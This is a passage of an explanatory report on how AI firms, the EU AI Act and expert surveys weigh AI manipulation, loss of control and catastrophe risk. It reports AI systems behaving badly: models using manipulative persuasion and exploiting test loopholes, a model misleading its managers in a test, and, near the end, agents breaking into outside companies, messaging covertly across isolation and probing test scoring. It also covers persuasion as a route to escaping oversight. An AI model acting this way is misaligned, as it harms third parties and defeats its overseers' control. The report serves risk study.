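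Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It also thinks such harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself, so it advises against security measures that would hold back innovation significantly. OpenAI goes further, since under its fifth criterion slow, reversible harm is a reason to have no threshold at all.

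Google DeepMind tests for this level with volunteers. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 British participants either discussed a topic with a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments about it. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a particular position and given it manipulative techniques it could use. They then measured changes in opinion and asked participants to sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

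Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not detectably more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when the researchers only asked it to help a simulated user reach a decision. The results did not come near the alert threshold, which the company sets below the critical level as an early warning.

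Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the next model was also below the alert threshold. Its highest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. For example, if 20% of people who read flashcards had changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked to the chatbot did.

That seemingly large result is hard to relate to the threshold, because the definition of the critical level contains no number and a changed opinion in a paid study is far less serious than severe harm. The effectiveness test also can't distinguish manipulation from good argument, since a chatbot that persuaded everybody with sound evidence would get a high score. Google DeepMind counts manipulative techniques separately, but it bases its decision mainly on effectiveness. Following El-Sayed and colleagues, it distinguishes harm to a person's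 ability to decide for themselves from the resulting damage, and its framework covers only the damage.

Setting a single threshold is also difficult because manipulation works better in some areas than in others. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine studies by the company in Britain, the United States and India, on topics including simulated investments and the choice of dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. The most worrying situations are the hardest to study, because researchers cannot ethically try to manipulate people into ruinous decisions. King reports that the company is still working out how to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

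The 2025 framework was more developed on manipulation than on the danger that a model might undermine human control. For the latter, Google DeepMind gave two levels that it called "illustrative" and no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, though it had separate thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, now requires the company to assess the risk to human control regularly, including the risk from using the model internally, once a model is good enough at understanding its own situation and avoiding basic oversight. It kept the exploratory level for manipulation, with somewhat stricter security. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's website at the end of July 2026.

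Other companies also disagreed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but considered the capability too poorly understood to make a commitment about it. Like OpenAI, it relied on usage rules, and in 2025 it caught the operator of about a hundred political personas by monitoring its own service.

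### The European ban and the Code of Practice

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers simple systems as well as the most capable models. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

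The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to assess four specified risks if they sign its safety chapter. Two are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The third is loss of control, which the Code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which it describes as deliberately distorting what people believe or do, whether the targets are large groups of the public or decision-makers whose choices have serious consequences.

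The Code does not rank the four risks by severity, and signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Its mention of decision-makers is useful because it could cover a campaign that deceives a few regulators without trying to change public opinion.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, agreeing to assess manipulation even though their own frameworks had no threshold for it. Google also signed, less than two months before it added a manipulation level to its framework. The Code may have influenced that decision, but *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the addition to the company's own research and does not mention the Code.

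| Rule in 2025 | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A user breaks the rules on political manipulation | Action against the misuse |
| Anthropic | A user breaks the rules on influence operations | Action against the misuse |
| Google DeepMind | A model could cause severe harm through manipulation | Safety case before public release |
| EU Code of Practice | A signatory develops one of the most capable models | Assessment, and safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
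| AI Act, Article 5 | A system manipulates people and significant harm is at least likely | Ban and possible fines |

A shopping chatbot that frightened a few hundred elderly customers into spending their savings would probably break the European ban, but the damage would be far too small to meet Google DeepMind's threshold. A new model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything might meet the threshold without breaking the ban if nobody had yet misused it.

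### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by Bengio and colleagues, classifies manipulation as a form of malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, in separate sections of its chapter on risks. It does not rank one above the other. Bengio and colleagues kept both when they narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

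They conclude that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective at manipulation as human-written content, and that people already use AI to manipulate others, though not yet widely. On loss of control, they conclude that current systems lack the capabilities for the grave scenarios but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They published this some months before AI agents acted without authorisation that summer.

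The evidence is incomplete for both manipulation and loss of control. Researchers have directly observed AI changing people's opinions, but they don't know how much damage this does in ordinary life. Nobody has observed the grave form of loss of control, so the evidence consists of what models can do and how they behave in tests. Those tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their rules may not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected.

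They also report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments were voluntary, so a company could drop a danger from its list, as OpenAI had done.

### Does manipulation need a threshold?

The best argument for relying on usage rules is that there is no obvious point at which persuasion becomes dangerous. In the British experiments, larger models were only slightly more persuasive, so the results suggest no natural threshold. The same ability can also be used to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into one, so a limit on persuasiveness would restrict good uses along with bad ones. The harm also depends heavily on how many people a campaign can reach, which laboratory tests do not measure.

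But other dangers lack a clear threshold too. OpenAI's "high" level for biology requires "meaningful" help for a novice, and what counts as meaningful is a matter of judgment. Companies accept vague thresholds there because the possible damage is enormous. So the dispute about manipulation is partly about whether it could ever do comparable damage, and nobody has good evidence on that.

Supporters of a threshold can point out that hundreds of millions of people may use one company's model. If that model turns out to be dangerously persuasive, the company can enforce its usage rules only against misuse that somebody notices. A threshold at least obliges the company to measure persuasiveness before release, which need not be very expensive, as Google DeepMind's study with 610 people shows. Without a threshold, a company could still run such tests, but it could also quietly stop.

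The other argument for a threshold is that persuasion might help an AI system escape oversight. OpenAI partly recognises this in its framework, where the research list includes deception that undermines safeguards. The list also includes the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, with "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving access or information. Persuasion therefore remains in the framework as a possible part of loss of control, although OpenAI removed it as a separate danger.

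Google DeepMind's threshold does little to address this argument because it covers only people misusing a model. The company separately tests for loss of control by examining whether a model can act unnoticed and understand its situation. The volunteers in the manipulation study were members of the public discussing assigned topics, so their answers are weak evidence about whether a model could persuade an experienced engineer to leave it running. Testing that would require participants who supervise AI systems for a living and a model with a reason to get around them.

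## Late 2025: 272 experts rate 24 risks by severity

The companies' disagreement over a threshold for manipulation was partly about how much damage manipulation could do. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the damage from 24 AI risks, and they published the results in June 2026. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest expected severity. False information came fifth, only 0.05 points behind on a five-point scale. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, ranked outside the top five, although the experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe.

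### The panel

Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database they had compiled and asked participants to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, mentions academics, national policymakers, risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine people said they worked for a company at the frontier of AI development.

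Participants decided which of the 24 risks fell within their expertise, and the number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight risks, which suggests that many were generalists rather than specialists in a single area such as election interference. Because the same people often rated several risks, comparisons between risks are a little safer. But the groups still differed, as 71 experts rated false information and 120 rated dangerous capabilities.

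### What they estimated

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

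The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are in this table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2, minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
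| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can remove |

Election interference counts as only "minor" here, although many people fear it more than any other result of AI persuasion. The column for toxic or malicious content lists nationwide disinformation as an example of "severe" harm. Two experts who expected the same propaganda campaign could therefore have rated it two levels apart, depending on which column they used.

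### The ratings

The next table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity, then the others that concern influence over people or misalignment. Saeri and colleagues report exact averages for the top five and show the rest in charts.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
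| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 125 | Outside top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | Outside top five | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | Outside top five | Over 5% | 5–10% |
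| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 93 | Outside top five | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | Outside top five | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 20th of 24 | Over 5% | 5–10% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised AI-made misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.

The experts expected mitigations to help with every risk, lowering mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, such as dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. Perhaps the experts considered these risks easier to reduce, or perhaps high estimates had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

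### Similar averages, different chances of catastrophe

Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information a 12.8% chance. The means are close because the experts expected false information to do more damage than dangerous capabilities if neither causes a catastrophe.

Judging by the published numbers, false information looks slightly worse than dangerous capabilities if catastrophic outcomes are excluded. For dangerous capabilities, the catastrophic level contributes 0.215 × 5 = 1.075 to the mean of 3.49. The remaining 2.415 comes from the other 78.5% of the probability, so the average level there is 2.415 ÷ 0.785, or about 3.1. The same calculation for false information gives 2.80 ÷ 0.872, or about 3.2. The experts considered non-catastrophic outcomes much more likely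 for both risks.

Ranking the risks by mean severity therefore hides a disagreement about what to prioritise. Someone trying to prevent the worst outcomes would put dangerous capabilities well ahead of false information, and misalignment ahead of it too, while someone trying to limit damage in an ordinary year might put false information first. The 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap slightly (16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9–18.1% for false information), but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Part of it may still reflect who answered, because different groups of experts gave the two estimates.

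### Where persuasion went

The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion and manipulation, so these results do not show that experts consider persuasion less severe than dangerous capabilities. The definition also includes deception, political strategy, weapons development, cyberattacks and a system's ability to copy itself. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, gave persuasion, surveillance and deepfakes as examples when he explained the category to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

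"False information", by contrast, covers AI systems that *inadvertently* produce or spread falsehoods, such as a chatbot that invents a court case. A government using a chatbot to write propaganda would fall under "disinformation, surveillance and influence". A headline reporting that experts ranked false information among the five most severe risks would be accurate, but readers would probably think of propaganda.

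Some of the experts also seem to have counted deliberate deception as false information. In their written comments on that category, one described scammers who use AI, and another wrote that misleading information keeps fascist governments in power. Saeri and colleagues had assigned deliberate deception to other categories, so the 12.8% may include some fear of disinformation.

Five of the 24 definitions include manipulation of people or politics: dangerous capabilities, disinformation, fraud, overreliance (because somebody can exploit a user's trust) and misalignment (because a system might manipulate people to gain power). If an AI system tricked an engineer into giving it a password, an expert could reasonably count the damage under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. No row in the table measures manipulation as a whole, and adding these five rows together would count some events more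 than once.

The top of the list has a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", because companies or countries in a race may release systems before they are safe. Raters have to imagine the accidents, attacks or falsehoods that would follow to judge its severity, and most of those are listed separately.

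### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities covers outcomes in which no one dies. In this study, a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, as does the global collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. Multiplying 21.5% by a million deaths therefore doesn't give a minimum expected death toll.

Several experts evidently thought of catastrophe in financial terms, spreading the $100 billion over five years and treating $20 billion a year as the threshold. One wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already cost more than this, and another said the same of cyberattacks that involve AI. For these experts, a "catastrophe" meant more of the harm that was already occurring.

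Another expert objected that the scale leaves out benefits. If a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total. That is catastrophic on this scale, the same rating as a pandemic that killed two million people. Yet the expert thought the job losses could happen in a future that is good for most people.

The scale may also rate political harm too low. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale has no separate level for extinction, so an expert who feared the end of humanity and one who feared expensive fraud could both have put 20% on "catastrophic", and the results would not show the difference.

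Some of this was hard to avoid, because any scale that compares discrimination, pollution and rogue AI has to equate harms that people will refuse to equate. Saeri and colleagues tested their scale beforehand with six experts, who persuaded them to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and one panel member asked where to put a loss of $50 billion.

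### How far to trust the percentages

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If a single event would trigger all of them, the combined chance might be little more than 21.5%, the highest individual estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

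They also compared their estimates with those from forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, since a forecast of 2% would count as consistent with the panel's 20%. Tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though a much worse event should also be much less likely.

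Letting people rate only their own subjects could have raised the estimates most for the most speculative dangers. Someone who dismisses misalignment as science fiction is unlikely to claim expertise in it, whereas even a security engineer who isn't worried about cyberattacks would claim expertise in them. This did not exclude every sceptic. One expert on misalignment argued that harm comes from human values built into a model and not from any goals of its own, while another expected systems by 2030 that could carry out long cyberattacks by themselves.

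The experts still disagreed after three rounds of discussion. They differed most over how much probability to give the catastrophic level, particularly for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. Saeri and colleagues defined a standard for consensus on other questions, such as who is responsible for each risk, but not on severity. The 21.5% is an average of widely different opinions, and perhaps few of the experts held that view.

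Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective limit. They later argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, citing examples from American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can base such limits on records of dam failures, but most of the 24 risks have no comparable records. The panel's estimates are still a good reason to investigate the dangers. Slattery similarly told Burnham that the results show what experts think is "worth paying attention to now", not what will definitely happen.

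### What concerned the panel most

The separate question on top concerns covered the same five years, and each expert could choose up to three risks from the whole list. The most frequent choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

If the experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen any given risk. Just over a quarter chose the leading one, a little more than twice that share. With 272 people, the five-point difference between first and fifth place could easily be due to chance. The experts clearly did not choose at random, but they didn't agree on which risk was greatest.

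The two risks closest to political manipulation both made this list, although neither was in the top five for severity. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel chose at least one of them, depending on how many experts chose both. For weapons and dangerous capabilities, which overlap in a similar way, the range is 26.8% to 48.4%. The totals therefore don't show whether more experts were worried about manipulated public opinion or about attacks, but the data are public, so anyone can count how many people chose both risks in each pair.

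Inadvertent false information was not among the top five concerns. False information ranked first in AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, but that survey covered lies and mistakes in one item. When the Delphi experts could distinguish between the two, more of them chose deliberate false information.

The experts had different kinds of reasons for being most concerned about a risk. One chose biased AI, AI-enabled misinformation and impersonation scams because these were already causing harm and did not depend on "speculative breakthroughs". Another chose loss of human agency partly because it would be neglected, while the best chance of preventing the worst cases might come within five years. An expert can hold this second view without thinking a catastrophe is likely by 2030. Concern also differed from severity for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

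### Manipulation as a route to permanent catastrophe

The Delphi experts judged each risk separately and over a five-year horizon. Some scholars argue that the greatest danger may come from several risks interacting over a longer period. If they are right, it's misleading to rank manipulation against existential scenarios, because manipulation could be one of the causes of an existential catastrophe.

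In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends human control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

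A calculation with invented numbers shows why lower resilience matters. Suppose a society faces ten serious crises in a century and has a 99% chance of recovering from each. The chance that it fails to recover at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Now suppose propaganda has left people unwilling to believe health officials or accept election results, and the chance of recovering from each crisis falls to 95%. The chance of at least one failure rises to about 40%, even though the crises are no worse. Historians might attribute the failure to the final pandemic or war rather than to propaganda, and an expert rating 24 separate risks might do the same.

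One member of the Delphi panel made a similar argument about consensus reality. The expert wrote that without agreed facts, markets, democracies and international law cannot function, and societies lose the means of coordination that prevent "species-level catastrophes". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity levels may be easier to imagine for attacks than for gradual social change, so the study could have underrated gradual harms.

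In *Gradual disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without a final shock. As Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument, power is distributed as it is today because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. As AI replaces people in these roles, their refusal to cooperate matters less. A government that raises revenue from automated companies and uses AI for administration and policing has less reason to fear a general strike.

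Persuasion could speed this up. If AI systems produce most of the news, entertainment and political argument, they help shape what people want. Citizens might keep voting but have less and less influence over the opinions behind their votes. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. The process resembles the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might be unable to reverse it even if they noticed. One Delphi expert referred directly to gradual disempowerment, and gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic mitigations.

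Manipulation may not lead so far. A member of the Delphi panel argued that more misinformation can do only limited further harm, because people know little and already receive falsehoods from sources such as television news. The persuasion experiments give this view some support, since most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. But those experiments measured opinions about particular policies, not whether years of contradictory messages make people stop trusting elections or doctors, as the accumulative argument requires.

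Societies also recover. They have regulated dangerous industries after disasters and overthrown governments that controlled the press, so calling a political decline "permanent" is a very strong claim. This is a serious problem for the accumulative argument, and its proponents should explain why recovery would fail this time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that past regimes often fell when soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders, and that a regime that depends on machines has fewer people who can refuse. How convincing this is depends on how completely AI can replace soldiers and officials, which nobody yet knows.

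Another objection is that well-aligned AI would protect people from disempowerment. If everyone had an assistant that understood politics and served its user's interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This might work, particularly if such assistants were widely available before people lost much power. But an assistant can serve its user faithfully and still make the collective problem worse. For example, each company's AI might correctly advise it to replace its managers because its competitors are doing so, even if all the managers would prefer that nobody did. People would then need laws or agreements as well as good assistants.

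Both arguments are also hard to test, because almost any harm from AI could count as a small contribution to an eventual collapse, and neither argument gives a point at which the damage becomes irreversible. Researchers could still test parts of them, for instance by checking whether employers and governments concede less to strikers in industries where AI can do the work. The arguments make it plausible that manipulation could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but they provide no probability to compare with the 17% for misalignment.

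## 2026: forecasts of mass death, and AI agents acting without authorization

The Delphi experts estimated harm over five years. In May and June 2026, another expert panel made forecasts as far ahead as 2100. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 2% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by then. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. By September, a few people at the leading AI companies were publicly giving much higher odds of disaster.

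### Who forecast what

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave of the survey, which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. An earlier wave, in August and September 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). More than half of those experts were economists or researchers at policy think tanks, so they are a very different group from the machine-learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

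Wave 9 respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

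Fifty deaths is a low threshold that a single plane crash can exceed. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Many of these events could happen without an AI system pursuing goals of its own. For example, a faulty program could easily kill 50 people by cutting off a city's power in winter. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast of serious accidents and attacks, and provides little information about existential scenarios.

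### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The larger catastrophe was one directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people today, within five years. The experts answered for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The last row of the table, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), shows the experts' answers when they did not have to assume either scenario.

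| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Rapid progress raises the estimate fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. Under rapid progress, the experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

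Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before that happened.

These numbers do not show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. Forecasting what will happen if an event occurs is different from forecasting what the event would cause, a known problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates with elections and the economy. For example, a forecaster might think AI can advance rapidly only if governments hardly regulate it. The rapid scenario would then look more dangerous partly because of weak regulation, which would also be dangerous if progress were slower.

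The slow scenario may not be a reliable baseline either. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critic objects that an earlier version of the scenario already assumed disputed advances, including in household robots. Experts who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view.

When the experts did not have to assume a scenario, their answers were closer to the slow column, which fits their other forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the median expert expected AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation to arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century. By contrast, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, as Portfolio reports.

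The panel may be underestimating the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In wave 8, the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If progress continues to be faster than the panel expects, the rapid column will become more relevant. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is only 5% even in that column, though that is very high for the deaths of 800 million people.

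### Why counting deaths leaves out manipulation

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders it asked about their greatest private fear named an engineered pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Axios called this plausible but not likely. A pathogen can kill 800 million people. For propaganda to cause deaths, people would have to act on it, for instance by refusing a vaccine or starting a war, so a forecaster could reasonably decide that AI had not directly caused those deaths.

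Manipulation mostly causes harms that a death toll doesn't measure, such as stolen elections, ruined reputations and lost savings. The University of Queensland (2026) makes a similar point about the Delphi study, in which experts were concerned that false information, overreliance on AI, fraud and scams could reshape society even without a catastrophe.

Two other questions in wave 9 capture more of this. In one, experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be rated authoritarian in 2040 by the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. But under rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more, which would mean two of today's eight large democracies becoming authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more.

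This is a forecast of enormous political harm, which the panel considers much more likely than mass death. It is less clear how much of the harm would involve persuasion, because the forecasters who expected the most backsliding wrote about surveillance, censorship and repression, and a government that can identify every protester may not need to persuade anyone. The published highlights don't include a matching figure for slow progress, so it's impossible to say how much of the 25% is due to AI.

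The other question was about money lost to cybercrime. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception to be a main cause of the increase, mentioning deepfakes, automated choice of victims and personalised messages.

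Fraud on this scale would not meet the panel's definition of a major harm event, because it consists of many small crimes. The experts also gave estimates for 2026 and 2028, and linear interpolation between their figures gives total losses from 2026 to 2030 of about $170 billion under slow progress and $240 billion under rapid progress. Both totals exceed the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, though they include crimes committed without AI.

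### How the thresholds compare

Several of these exercises treat a sum of money as equivalent to a number of deaths. Dividing the sum by the number of deaths shows how much the exercises differ. The third row is one of the thresholds in forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from AI models in September 2026.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money that counts instead | Money per death |
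|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | Over 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Forecasts by AI models, example | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | About 800 million | None | – |

These ratios differ by a factor of 20,000, though nobody meant them as the value of a life. In the Delphi study, an expert thinking about money could reach the highest level quite easily, while one thinking about deaths would need a disaster on the scale of a major war. In LEAP's question about harm events, the death threshold is easier to meet, since far more accidents kill 50 people than cost $100 billion.

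The two panels' answers seem to conflict. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added safeguards. The LEAP experts' medians imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The LEAP outcome should be more likely because it requires far fewer deaths. One possible explanation is that LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts could add up the harm from five years of fraud and cyberattacks. The Delphi study also counted the collapse of democracy, and it reported averages rather than medians.

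The median of 10% in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 is also higher than the LEAP experts' 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. AI Impacts asked about extinction, a far worse outcome, but it also counted permanent disempowerment and set no deadline.

Press reports of the Delphi study often lost these distinctions. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claimed in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which confuses an average probability with a share of respondents. Axios gave the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities as 12%, the study's estimate with extra safeguards, while NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gave it as 21.5%, the study's estimate without them. NDTV Profit did mention that losses of over $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.

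### Agents that entered other companies' systems

All the human forecasts above were made before the summer of 2026. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Other developers soon reported similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

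OpenAI and METR later reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

These incidents are better evidence than most earlier tests of AI misbehaviour. Researchers had invented the whole situation in which Claude Opus 3 gave its supposed managers a misleading answer about a copied model, whereas Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part. The Hugging Face case also met the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for grave loss of control: the agents were capable enough to break in, they acted without permission, and a badly secured test gave them the opportunity.

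The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems want power or would resist people who tried to stop them. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, so attacking computers was part of their task, but they attacked the wrong ones. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI moved to contain them once it discovered what they had done. The damage was also far below 50 deaths or $100 billion.

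The attack fits the broad definition of loss of control fairly well, since the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and OpenAI could not stop what it didn't know about. It does not fit the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

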